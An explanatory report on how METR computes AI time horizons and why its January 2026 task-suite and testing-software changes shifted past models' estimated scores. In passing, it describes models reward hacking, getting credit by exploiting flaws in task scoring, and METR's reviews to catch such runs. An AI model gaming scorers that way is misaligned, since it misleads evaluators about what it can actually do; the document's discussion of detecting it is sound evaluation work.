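# Revisions of METR's time-horizon task suite and the re-estimation of past models

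## How a time horizon is calculated, and which parts can be revised

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, mainly in software engineering and machine-learning research. In March 2025 its researchers proposed measuring a model's ability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates, and people widely share the resulting chart as a picture of how fast AI is improving.

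METR has revised figures on that chart after publishing them. It has enlarged the set of tasks, moved to new testing software, corrected an error in its curve fitting and, in November 2026, added much longer tasks. Some of these changes led METR to re-estimate models, meaning that it calculated new horizons for models that already had published ones. Which earlier estimates a change affects depends on which step of the calculation it alters.

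A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon also does not have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

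### From a set of tasks to one score

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had the longest horizon in METR's first set of results, so its score is a convenient example.

METR calculates a set of time horizons from a task suite, which is a fixed collection of tasks. The suite of March 2025, which METR now labels Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1), had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, most of which take a person more than four minutes. RE-Bench supplied six research problems in machine learning, such as recovering as much of a damaged language model's performance as possible. The other 66 tasks came from SWAA, a set of single-step tasks such as filling in one missing word of code, some of which take a person less than two seconds. (This breakdown, from the March 2025 paper, adds up to 169; METR's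 later posts give 170.) METR wrote SWAA because it wanted scores for GPT-2 and GPT-3, which failed at everything that took a person more than a minute. A program scores every task.

Next, METR times people doing the tasks. It hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and paid bonuses for success and speed. METR calls these people baseliners, and a successful timed attempt a human baseline. The length of a task is the geometric mean of its successful baseline times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. RE-Bench baseliners instead had a fixed eight hours to score as high as they could, so METR rates each RE-Bench task at eight hours and uses the average human score as the pass mark. METR had no usable baseline for 21 HCAST tasks, so researchers estimated their lengths themselves.

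The model then attempts each task through a scaffold, a program that runs the model's Python code and system commands, shows it the results and asks for the next step, until the model submits an answer or reaches a usage limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about eight separate attempts at each task. METR counts each attempt as a pass or a failure, using a threshold set at human performance to convert graded results. Reviewers also look for reward hacks, in which a model gets credit by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and re-score runs where necessary.

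The outcome is a long table with a human time and a success rate for each task. METR fits an S-shaped curve to it, the logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks towards near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task and t is the human time for that task. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is one half. So when t equals h, the difference of the logarithms is zero and p is 50%, which makes h the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer, with a larger β meaning a faster fall. For each model, METR's program searches for the values of h and β that make the recorded passes and failures most likely.

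If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the formula gives an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task. If β is 2 with the same h, the chances become 94%, 50% and 6%. The 50% horizon stays the same, but the 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds four times in five, rises from 15 minutes to 30. In a post of 20 March 2026 on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the 80% horizon in general as h × (1/4)^(1/β). The March 2025 paper's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes, imply a slope close to 1.

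Some tasks belong to families of closely related tasks. To keep a large family from dominating the fit, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a task in a family of 16 counts for a quarter of its full weight. METR also calculates a confidence interval for each horizon by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and runs many times and recalculating the horizon each time. In the January 2026 post that announced a revised suite, METR (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet's TH1 horizon as 56 minutes, with an interval from 28 to 94. Because the interval is so wide, a later estimate could differ considerably without contradicting this one.

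The curve also assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time along the whole range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs with a more flexible curve. Difficulty turned out to be nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A later analyst can reasonably change the choice of curve, though this result does not make METR's horizons wrong.

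### From horizons to a doubling time

The doubling time is how long it takes the best models' horizon to double. To estimate it, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. Steady doubling appears as a straight line on this plot, and the line's slope gives the doubling time.

Two models are enough to show how a doubling time is calculated. OpenAI's first GPT-4, from March 2023, had a TH1 horizon of 5.4 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 23 months later, had a horizon of 56 minutes, about ten times as long. That is roughly 3.4 doublings, or one every seven months. If METR had estimated GPT-4's horizon at 2.7 minutes, half as long, there would have been one more doubling in the same period, and the doubling time would have been a little over five months. Halving both horizons would have left the doubling time unchanged. A revision therefore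 changes the trend only when it changes the horizons of older and newer models by different factors.

ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people changed the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

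Extrapolations of the chart are more sensitive to the doubling time than to the starting horizon. The March 2025 paper started from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and, using a doubling time of 218 days, projected that models would reach a horizon of one month of human work (167 hours) in about 4.8 years. A doubling time twice as long would add another 4.8 years to that projection, while a starting horizon half as long would add 0.6 years.

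"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" reported that the time horizon of frontier models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (212 days, with a confidence interval of 171 to 249). The estimate used 11 models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Exponential growth fitted the data well, and METR found that linear and hyperbolic growth fitted much worse. METR also thought that growth might have sped up in 2024, but had few models to judge from.

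The suite was weakest on long tasks, with only 14 of its 170 tasks taking people eight hours or more. A suite can measure a horizon precisely only if it has enough tasks of about that length, so every suite has a measurement ceiling, above which its horizons mean little. This was not a pressing problem for models with horizons under an hour, but it had become one by early 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning it had few tasks left that the best models could not do.

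METR has since replaced its March 2025 figures. By January 2026 it had TH1 horizons for 33 models, and the doubling time on that suite had fallen from 212 days to 196. Since then it has treated the revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), as current. The old and new figures are easy to confuse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, attributes a doubling every four months to the original plot, whose headline figure was seven months. Four months is closer to METR's later estimate for models released since 2023.

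### Releases and corrections, March 2025 to November 2026

- March 2025: METR publishes the method and the first horizons (TH1, 170 tasks).
- April to December 2025: METR adds new models to TH1 as they come out, among them o3 and o4-mini (16 April), GPT-5 (6 August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (30 September), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (19 November) and Claude Opus 4.5 (19 December).
- 29 January 2026: METR releases TH1.1, with 228 tasks and new testing software, and re-estimates 14 of the 33 models.
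- 3 and 4 February 2026: METR adds Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and lists GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a second time, now on the new suite.
- 20 February 2026: METR adds Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex.
- 3 March 2026: METR removes a mistaken penalty term from the curve fitting.
- 10 and 15 April 2026: METR adds GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.
- 8 May 2026: METR adds an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current suite.
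- 20 November 2026: METR adds the Time Horizon 2 (TH2) tasks, some of them more open-ended and many far longer for people than the original ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present the update.

### The parts that can change

Only some revisions require METR to run the models again. METR keeps a record of which attempts passed and which failed, so if only the human times or the curve change, it can recalculate every past score from this record, including those of models that are no longer publicly available. Outsiders can do the same, because METR publishes its analysis code and data.

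New tasks and new testing software are harder to apply to old models, because the models have to be run again, which is sometimes impossible. In January 2026, according to METR, some models were no longer available, others (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) would have needed large changes to the scaffold, and others had been too far behind the frontier at release to affect the trend. To extend the trend back to 2019, METR combined the old horizons of the three GPT models with the new horizons of other models. This makes a stitched trend, a single line through horizons from different versions of the suite.

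METR fits each model's curve independently, so adding a model doesn't change the other models' horizons. It can change the doubling time, because the trend line is fitted to the models on the chart. METR warns against treating its coverage as complete. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

| Part | What METR has to redo | Past scores | Future scores |
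|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the suite | Run models on new or altered tasks, then refit | Change only for the models METR re-estimates | Change |
| Human times for the tasks | Refit | Change for all models | Change |
| Testing software and scaffold | Run models again, then refit | Change only for the models METR runs again | Change |
| Fitting method | Refit | Change for all models | Change |
| Models METR chooses to score | Refit the trend line only | No change, though the doubling time can move | No change, though the doubling time can move |

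## January 2026: the task suite grows from 170 to 228 tasks

On 29 January 2026 METR released TH1.1, which has 228 tasks, up from 170. A week earlier, in a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) had explained that its researchers did only as much work on the first suite as a solid result required, because writing tasks and timing people on them are both very expensive. That suite was enough in March 2025, but too few of its tasks took longer than two hours to test newer models well. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post of December 2025, also complained that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that then mattered most, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon significantly.

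### What METR changed

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53 of those it kept. All the new tasks came from HCAST, which has 189 tasks in 78 families, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). METR had left these tasks out in 2025, and they later passed its quality checks.

| Source | TH1 | Added | Removed | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 0 | 0 | 66 |
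| HCAST | 97 | 73 | 13 | 157 |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 170 | 73 | 15 | 228 |

METR's announcement gives only the totals. The old counts by source come from Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, and the new ones come from METR's March 2026 post on modelling assumptions. The removals are calculated from the difference between the two. Transformer counts seven RE-Bench tasks, one more than the March 2025 paper described, which accounts for the task missing from that paper's breakdown.

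Of the 53 altered tasks, 27 got only a new definition, 13 got only a new human time, and 13 got both. Another 102 tasks carried over unchanged. More than half of the new suite (126 of 228 tasks) is therefore new or altered, a large change for an update from version 1.0 to 1.1.

METR also has new results on many of the tasks it did not change. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, compared METR's two public data releases and found that they share 155 tasks but only 1,707 of the newer release's 24,008 runs. Almost all the runs behind the new horizons are therefore new, and some of the change in scores is due to chance. Zhao also counted 50 task families in the old data and 79 in the new, so the additions include new kinds of problem as well as more versions of old ones.

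### How a faulty task distorts a score

METR removed or rewrote tasks mainly because their descriptions were confusing, because models could easily get credit without doing the work, or because the scoring program had errors. How much damage one faulty task does depends on the model. If the slope β of the fitted curve stays fixed, a single attempt pulls the logarithm of the horizon up or down in proportion to

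β(S − p)

where S is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and p is the chance of passing that the curve predicts. The fit settles on the horizon at which all these pulls, weighted by family size, cancel out. A result that the curve already predicts has almost no effect.

For example, if the slope is 1, the curve gives GPT-4 from March 2023, whose old horizon was 5.4 minutes, a 1% chance on an eight-hour task and a 35% chance on a ten-minute task. Failing the ten-minute task therefore lowers its horizon about thirty times as much as failing the eight-hour one. Claude Opus 4.5, whose old horizon was 289 minutes, has a 38% chance on the eight-hour task, so passing or failing it changes the model's horizon noticeably.

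Confusing instructions usually lower a model's score, because the model fails tasks it could have done. They can also raise the score, because METR generally gives people the same instructions, and people who struggle to understand them take longer. The task is then rated as longer than it should be, and any model that passes it gets too much credit. People who fail because of the instructions do not affect the rating, since METR excludes failed baselines from its human times.

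A task that is easy to game raises scores, because a model that games it gets credit for completing a task of that human length. METR searches for such runs using language models, keywords and manual checks before its reviewers step in. Rewriting the task removes the loophole, so the score no longer depends on a reviewer noticing that a model gamed it.

A scoring program that accepts wrong answers raises a model's estimated time horizon, and one that rejects right answers usually lowers it. For very strong models, however, wrongly failing short tasks can lengthen the 50% horizon. METR found this in a March 2026 post by recalculating Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at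 a longer task length. The effect was large only for Opus 4.6, whose horizon was closest to the upper end of the suite's task lengths.

METR's announcement does not give the number of tasks with each fault, so readers cannot tell from it whether the repairs raised or lowered scores overall.

### The re-estimated horizons

METR's announcement lists old and new figures for seven of the 14 re-estimated models. The models appear here in order of release, with figures in minutes and METR's 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

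| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 [2.5, 10.3] | 3.5 [1.6, 6.9] | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 [4.0, 16.1] | 3.6 [1.6, 7.5] | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 [28, 94] | 60 [32, 106] | +7% |
| o3 | 94 [48, 165] | 121 [74, 201] | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 [44, 144] | 101 [58, 170] | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 [68, 281] | 214 [117, 480] | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 [110, 1,268] | 320 [170, 729] | +11% |

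The estimated horizons of the two GPT-4 models fell, and those of the five models from 2025 rose. The increases were not consistently larger for stronger models, and some comparisons between neighbouring models changed. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon more than 1.5 times the March version's on the old suite, but the two are level on the new one. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's before the revision and 1.5 times GPT-5's after it.

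METR notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. The November 2023 GPT-4 is an exception, since its new estimate of 3.6 minutes is just below the old lower bound of 4.0. The agreement for the other six models is only mildly reassuring, because METR's intervals account for the variation from drawing a completely different set of tasks. The two suites share 155 tasks, so one would expect the estimates to move much less than the intervals allow.

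METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small part to its simultaneous switch of testing software from Vivaria to Inspect. Its evidence comes from running three models on both suites within each program. On Vivaria, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes on the old suite to 6 on the new one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stayed at 56, and o3's rose from 94 to 116. On Inspect, GPT-4o's went from 6 to 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 59 to 57, and o3's from 78 to 119. The new tasks therefore lowered the estimate for the weakest model and raised it for the strongest on both programs, although the size of the shift varied.

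Zhao refitted METR's public runs with a different procedure and also found that the newer models' time horizons rose from the old suite to the new one: o3 from 107 minutes to 188, GPT-5 from 121 to 241, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 132 to 294. Because both analyses used the same data, this checks METR's fitting but not its tasks. Zhao's 132 minutes for Opus 4.5 is less than half of METR's 289 on the same suite. The old suite constrained that model's score so weakly that a different way of selecting and fitting the runs could halve it.

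### The models METR left out

Nineteen of the 33 models kept only their old horizons. METR said these models were no longer available, needed a different scaffold, or had been too far behind the best models at release to affect the trend. The last reason probably covers the open-weight models METR scored during 2025, such as those from DeepSeek and Qwen.

METR ran the March 2023 GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1-preview on the new tasks shortly before the two models were withdrawn. It had to run them on Vivaria because it was not yet using Inspect for them, so their new horizon estimates combine the new task suite with the old software.

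The three reasons fit some recent models less well. METR's January table has no new figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, all released in 2025. METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the new suite five days after the suite's release, so its missing figure was only a delay. In the meantime, models that METR had not yet re-estimated looked weaker than they were next to those it had. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 122 minutes, had been 16 minutes behind GPT-5 on the old suite. Comparing its old score with GPT-5's new one would have shown a gap of 92 minutes.

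### What the extra long tasks bought

The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR wanted them mostly for models like Claude Opus 4.5. In METR's January note on limitations, Thomas Kwa gave that model's horizon as around 4 hours 49 minutes and said he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

The fit needs tasks on both sides of the point where a model's success rate drops to 50%. The old suite had few tasks beyond five hours, so a random resample sometimes contained hardly any that Opus 4.5 failed, and the fitted curve then crossed 50% at a very long task length. These resamples stretched the upper end of the interval to 1,268 minutes (about 21 hours), 4.4 times the point estimate. On the new suite, the upper end is 729 minutes (about 12 hours), 2.3 times the point estimate. The lower end also moved closer to the point estimate, from 110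 minutes to 170.

The other models in the table gained much less. GPT-5's upper bound was 2.0 times its point estimate before the revision and 2.2 times after. The intervals for the two GPT-4 models also became slightly wider in proportion to their scores. New tasks tighten a model's estimate only if their lengths are near its horizon, and the old suite already had plenty of tasks that take between a few minutes and two hours.

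Even for Opus 4.5, the narrower interval covers only the uncertainty captured by METR's resampling. The resampling treats each task's length as known, although people have completed only 5 of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions.

### Where the fall in the GPT-4 scores came from

METR does not name the tasks responsible for the 35% and 57% falls, which are large for models whose abilities had not changed. It has published the results of individual runs for both suites, so anyone can look for those tasks. The most direct test would be to re-estimate each GPT-4 model's horizon on only the 102 unaltered tasks, then add the altered and new tasks in groups and see when the horizon drops. Neither METR nor the later reanalyses by Zhao and Fithian report such a breakdown. Zhao repeated an analysis using only tasks with a single version, but did so to study a different question and gives results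 only for the strongest models.

Software cannot explain the fall in the March 2023 model's estimated time horizon, because METR ran that model on Vivaria both times. The estimate for GPT-4o, the closest comparison, fell by the same 35% when METR changed only the suite. Software may explain some of the November 2023 model's larger fall, because METR's new run used Inspect, and GPT-4o did somewhat worse on Inspect than on Vivaria.

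The longest tasks are also an unlikely cause. Failing an eight-hour task barely lowers the estimate for a model with a five-minute horizon, because its curve already predicts failure. At most 26 of the 31 long tasks can be from HCAST, since the five RE-Bench tasks each count as eight hours. So at least 47 of the 73 new tasks take less than eight hours, and the shorter ones among them could have lowered GPT-4's estimate. SWAA is an unlikely source because METR neither added nor removed any of its tasks. The probable cause is a group of new or rewritten HCAST tasks that take people between a few minutes and about an hour, and that GPT-4 failed more often than its old curve predicted.

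The fall did not require a dramatic change in results. With a slope of 1, the March 2023 model's drop from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 means its predicted chance of completing a 5.4-minute task fell from 50% to 39%. The November model's predicted chance of completing an 8.5-minute task fell from 50% to 30%.

Horizon estimates in this range also shift easily. Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems, and GPT-4's old and new horizons all lie in that range. Where success barely depends on task length, the curve is almost flat, so a small change in the success rate greatly shifts the point where it crosses 50%. Fithian refitted six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes using the more flexible curve, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals even though the tasks and runs were the same. GPT-4's fall from 8.5 minutes to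 3.6 is therefore weaker evidence about its ability than an equal proportional fall would be for a model with a horizon of several hours.

An outsider who found the responsible tasks would still have an incomplete explanation. METR has published the instructions and solutions for only 34 of the 228 tasks (one in SWAA, 28 in HCAST and all five in RE-Bench), partly to keep the rest out of training data. For most of the others, an analyst can see how often each model passed but cannot check whether a rewritten task became harder or simply fairer.

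### Measuring a slightly different quantity

METR's explanation for the pattern is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Fithian defines the 50% horizon in terms of a large population of possible tasks from which METR draws its suite. The horizon is the task length at which a model's average chance of success, over all tasks in the population that take people that long, equals one half. METR's estimate becomes more precise if it draws more tasks from the same population, but a different population changes the horizon it is estimating, so neither the old figure nor the new one has to be wrong.

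The new suite lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised GPT-5's, so for their length, the shorter new tasks must be harder for an AI than the old ones, and the longer new tasks easier. Tasks that were harder at every length would have lowered every model's horizon. Overestimating the length of the longer tasks could make them seem easier, because a model that passes a six-hour task labelled as ten hours is scored as passing a ten-hour task. The published figures are not enough to distinguish such an error from a real difference in the tasks.

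METR calls the shift a natural consequence of updating its pool of tasks without rigid selection criteria, and thinks the better suite justifies it. Both suites draw on HCAST, but METR had not written down in advance which kinds of task the full collection should represent, or in what proportions. Its principles were spread over several documents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the March 2025 paper under its later title, had described three datasets meant to capture the skills that research and software engineering require. METR had set out further principles in its requirements for outside task writers and in a post that applied the method to other fields.

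METR had already warned in its January note that the population behind the suite was not well defined, and that reasonable ways of extending it could give quite different trends. METR gave the example of collaboration. Every task in the suite is self-contained, whereas most human projects that last for months involve working with other people. An AI with a three-year horizon might replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone. The suite can't show which, because none of its tasks involves interacting with a human.

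By March 2026, METR considered the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any choice of curve. The suite has only about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours, so the kinds of task that happen to be common at a given length strongly influence the result. METR estimated that this effect is often a factor of two in either direction. Of the seven models in the January table, only the November 2023 GPT-4 had its estimate change by more than a factor of two.

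## January 2026: the change of testing software

METR changed its task suite and its testing software in the same release, TH1.1. It moved from Vivaria, a system it had built in 2023, to Inspect, a widely used open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the home page of its *Vivaria* documentation, METR also recommends Inspect for new projects. Because both the tasks and the software changed, both contribute to the difference between a model's old and new horizons. To separate the two effects, METR ran several models on both Vivaria and Inspect. On average the software made little difference, but it changed some models' horizons by about a third.

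### How testing software can change a score

Testing software runs the attempts used to calculate time horizons. For each attempt, it sets up a container (an isolated computing environment) with the task's files, connects the scaffold to the model, enforces limits, runs the scoring program and saves a log. Vivaria and Inspect both do this, but their designs differ. METR's *Comparison with Inspect* (2024) describes Vivaria as a central server that runs agents inside the task's own container, and Inspect as a command-line tool that gives agents separate sandboxes for running code. METR had also written its tasks in its own format, which Inspect could not read without an added library.

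A change of scaffold is the most obvious way the move from Vivaria to Inspect could affect scores. METR mostly used Modular and Triframe on Vivaria, and mostly uses Triframe and ReAct on Inspect. Modular and ReAct are both simple loops of commands and results. In Triframe, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the model writes a plan before each step, proposes three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, and scores all six twice on a scale from −2 to 2. Triframe then runs the command with the highest average.

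METR calls Modular "very similar to ReAct", but two simple loops can still differ in their instructions to the model, their tools and their rules for ending an attempt. The UK AI Security Institute divides an Inspect evaluation into datasets, solvers and scorers, and a solver can be anything from a single prompt to a complete scaffold. According to the institute's *inspect_ai.agent* reference page, the ReAct solver has a default system prompt, which users can replace, and runs until the model calls a tool named "submit". By default the model gets one submission. If a tester allows more, the model can try again after a wrong answer, which can raise its pass rate even though the model is the same.

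When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it used an OpenAI interface that did not let the scaffold request several candidate replies in one call. The scaffold therefore used more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) for each action. METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest until then, so that the model would not run out, but tokens beyond the first 5 million helped only modestly.

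Even the memory available to a container can change a result. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. Infrastructure errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability, caused 5.8% of attempts to fail under the strictest limits and 0.5% with no limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits. Fewer crashes explained only part of this gain, because with plenty of memory the model could also use approaches that a small container would not support, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, whose coding tasks need fewer resources, five times the memory added only 1.54 percentage points.

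### Five models on the old tasks

METR compared Vivaria and Inspect by running five models on the TH1 tasks in both. The horizons below are in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 [4.2, 18.1] | 6.0 [2.8, 12.4] | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 [29, 94] | 59 [27, 114] | +5% |
| o3 | 94 [49, 171] | 78 [39, 150] | −17% |
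| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 [56, 247] | 164 [71, 437] | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 [104, 1,285] | 270 [106, 1,258] | −7% |

Three of the five time horizons fell and two rose. The large changes partly cancel, so the geometric mean is a fall of about 6%. The typical change, in either direction, was a factor of about 1.23.

Every Inspect estimate lies within the Vivaria interval for the same model, but those intervals are again too wide to make this a strong test. METR therefore also ran a paired t-test for each model. It subtracted the success rate on Inspect from the success rate on Vivaria for each task, then checked whether the average difference was too large to be due to chance. Pairing removes the variation caused by some tasks being harder than others.

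GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on Vivaria, and the other three models showed no significant difference. METR concluded that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, and for some reason performed slightly better with Vivaria's.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate did not change significantly, but its horizon rose by 34%, from 122 minutes to 164. If the slope of its fitted curve is 1, its predicted chance of success on a 122-minute task went from 50% to 57%. A few extra passes on tasks of about that length can raise the horizon this much while barely changing the average success rate over the whole suite.

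METR then compared the five models' scores on the two programs task by task. Scores were higher on Vivaria for 51 tasks and on Inspect for 31. Only three tasks differed significantly, and chance alone would produce about four significant results among those 82 at the usual 5% threshold. The move is therefore unlikely to have badly broken many tasks, although a test based on five models per task would miss smaller problems.

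The 51 to 31 split is harder to attribute to chance. If each task were equally likely to favour either program, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, or more often if related tasks tend to favour the same one. METR thinks the split probably arose because GPT-4o and o3 did better on Vivaria across many tasks. It examined the tasks with the largest differences and found no systematic pattern.

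### Separating the tasks from the software

METR's runs of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 on both suites give a horizon, in minutes, for every combination of suite and software.

| Model | Old suite, Vivaria | Old suite, Inspect | New suite, Vivaria | New suite, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

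Comparing the two suites on either program gives the effect of the tasks, and comparing the two programs on either suite gives the effect of the software.

| Model | Task effect on Vivaria | Task effect on Inspect | Software effect on old suite | Software effect on new suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −35% | −17% | −35% | −17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | −3% | +5% | +2% |
| o3 | +23% | +53% | −17% | +3% |

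o3's horizon rose from 94 minutes to 119, or 27%, when METR changed both the tasks and the testing software. If METR had changed the tasks first, the horizon would have risen to 116 minutes on Vivaria (+23%), and the move to Inspect would then have added 3%. If METR had changed the software first, the horizon would have fallen to 78 minutes (−17%), and the new tasks would then have raised it to 119 (+53%). The increase attributed to the new tasks is therefore 23% or 53%, depending on which change comes first.

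Neither order is more correct. One compromise is the geometric mean of the two estimates for each effect, which gives about +37% for the tasks and about −8% for the software. This is a convention for dividing the total change and does not explain why the software lowered o3's horizon on one suite but not the other.

One possible reason is that some faulty old tasks, which METR later removed or rewrote, hurt o3 more on Inspect than on Vivaria, and another is chance. METR's announcement gives two estimates for o3 on the new suite and Inspect, 119 minutes in this comparison and 121 in the main results. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it gives 57 and 60. METR does not explain these gaps, which are about as large as the effects of the software change on the new suite for these two models.

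The best way to measure chance variation would be to run a model twice on the same tasks with the same software and compare its time horizons. METR's announcement includes no such repeat. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 attempts at a similar kind of test, the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. Scores based on a single attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the attempt. METR makes several attempts per task, which reduces this kind of random spread. Averaging eight independent attempts cuts it to about a third.

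The averages support METR's view that the software's share of the changes was small. The new software lowered horizons by about 6% on average for the five models on the old suite and about 5% for the three on the new one. GPT-4o is an exception. Changing only the tasks and changing only the software each cut its horizon to 6 minutes, so the two effects are equal in the table. This is approximate because METR rounded the new-suite horizons to whole minutes. Before rounding, the software effect on the new suite could have been anywhere from zero to a 31% reduction.

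The comparison also leaves out the two models whose published horizons changed most, GPT-5 and the November 2023 version of GPT-4. METR gives no Vivaria results for GPT-5 on the new suite and no Inspect results for either model on the old one, so attributing their changes mainly to the new tasks means generalising from other models. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR gives results for three of the four combinations of software and suite. Its horizon fell from 289 minutes to 270 with the change of software, then rose 19% to 320 with the new tasks, for a published net increase of 11%.

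The new horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 still comes from Vivaria. If moving to Inspect reduced this horizon by as much as it reduced GPT-4o's on the new suite, it would be about 2.9 minutes.

### Choosing a scaffold for each model

The choice of scaffold can change a model's score even when the testing software stays the same. Before a full evaluation, METR tries the model on a small, separate set of development tasks, chooses a suitable scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. A published horizon therefore describes a model together with the scaffold METR chose for it. In a 13 February note, METR (2026) mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. Using the same scaffold for both would probably have lowered one of their horizons.

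A better scaffold could also give METR a reason to raise an old score. The obvious candidates are Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. The February note uses the new suite to compare Opus 4.5 on Claude Code with Opus 4.5 on ReAct, and GPT-5 on Codex with GPT-5 on Triframe. Claude Code produced a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of METR's random resamples, practically a tie. Codex produced a longer horizon than Triframe in only 14.5%, though the difference was not statistically significant.

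METR checked whether its setup had put the companies' agents at a disadvantage. It reviewed tasks on which the agents did much worse and re-scored some correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because of extra spaces or line breaks. It also raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 on Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed the horizon. The two agents' remaining weaknesses seemed to come partly from their intended use. GPT-5 on Codex, for example, often ended by offering further help to a user who did not exist.

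The earlier test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had produced a larger gap. The model had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold and an estimated horizon of less than one hour with Codex. The size of the gap is uncertain because METR could not use exactly the same tasks for both measurements. But a poor match between model and scaffold can evidently affect the measured horizon more than the move from Vivaria to Inspect did for any of the five models.

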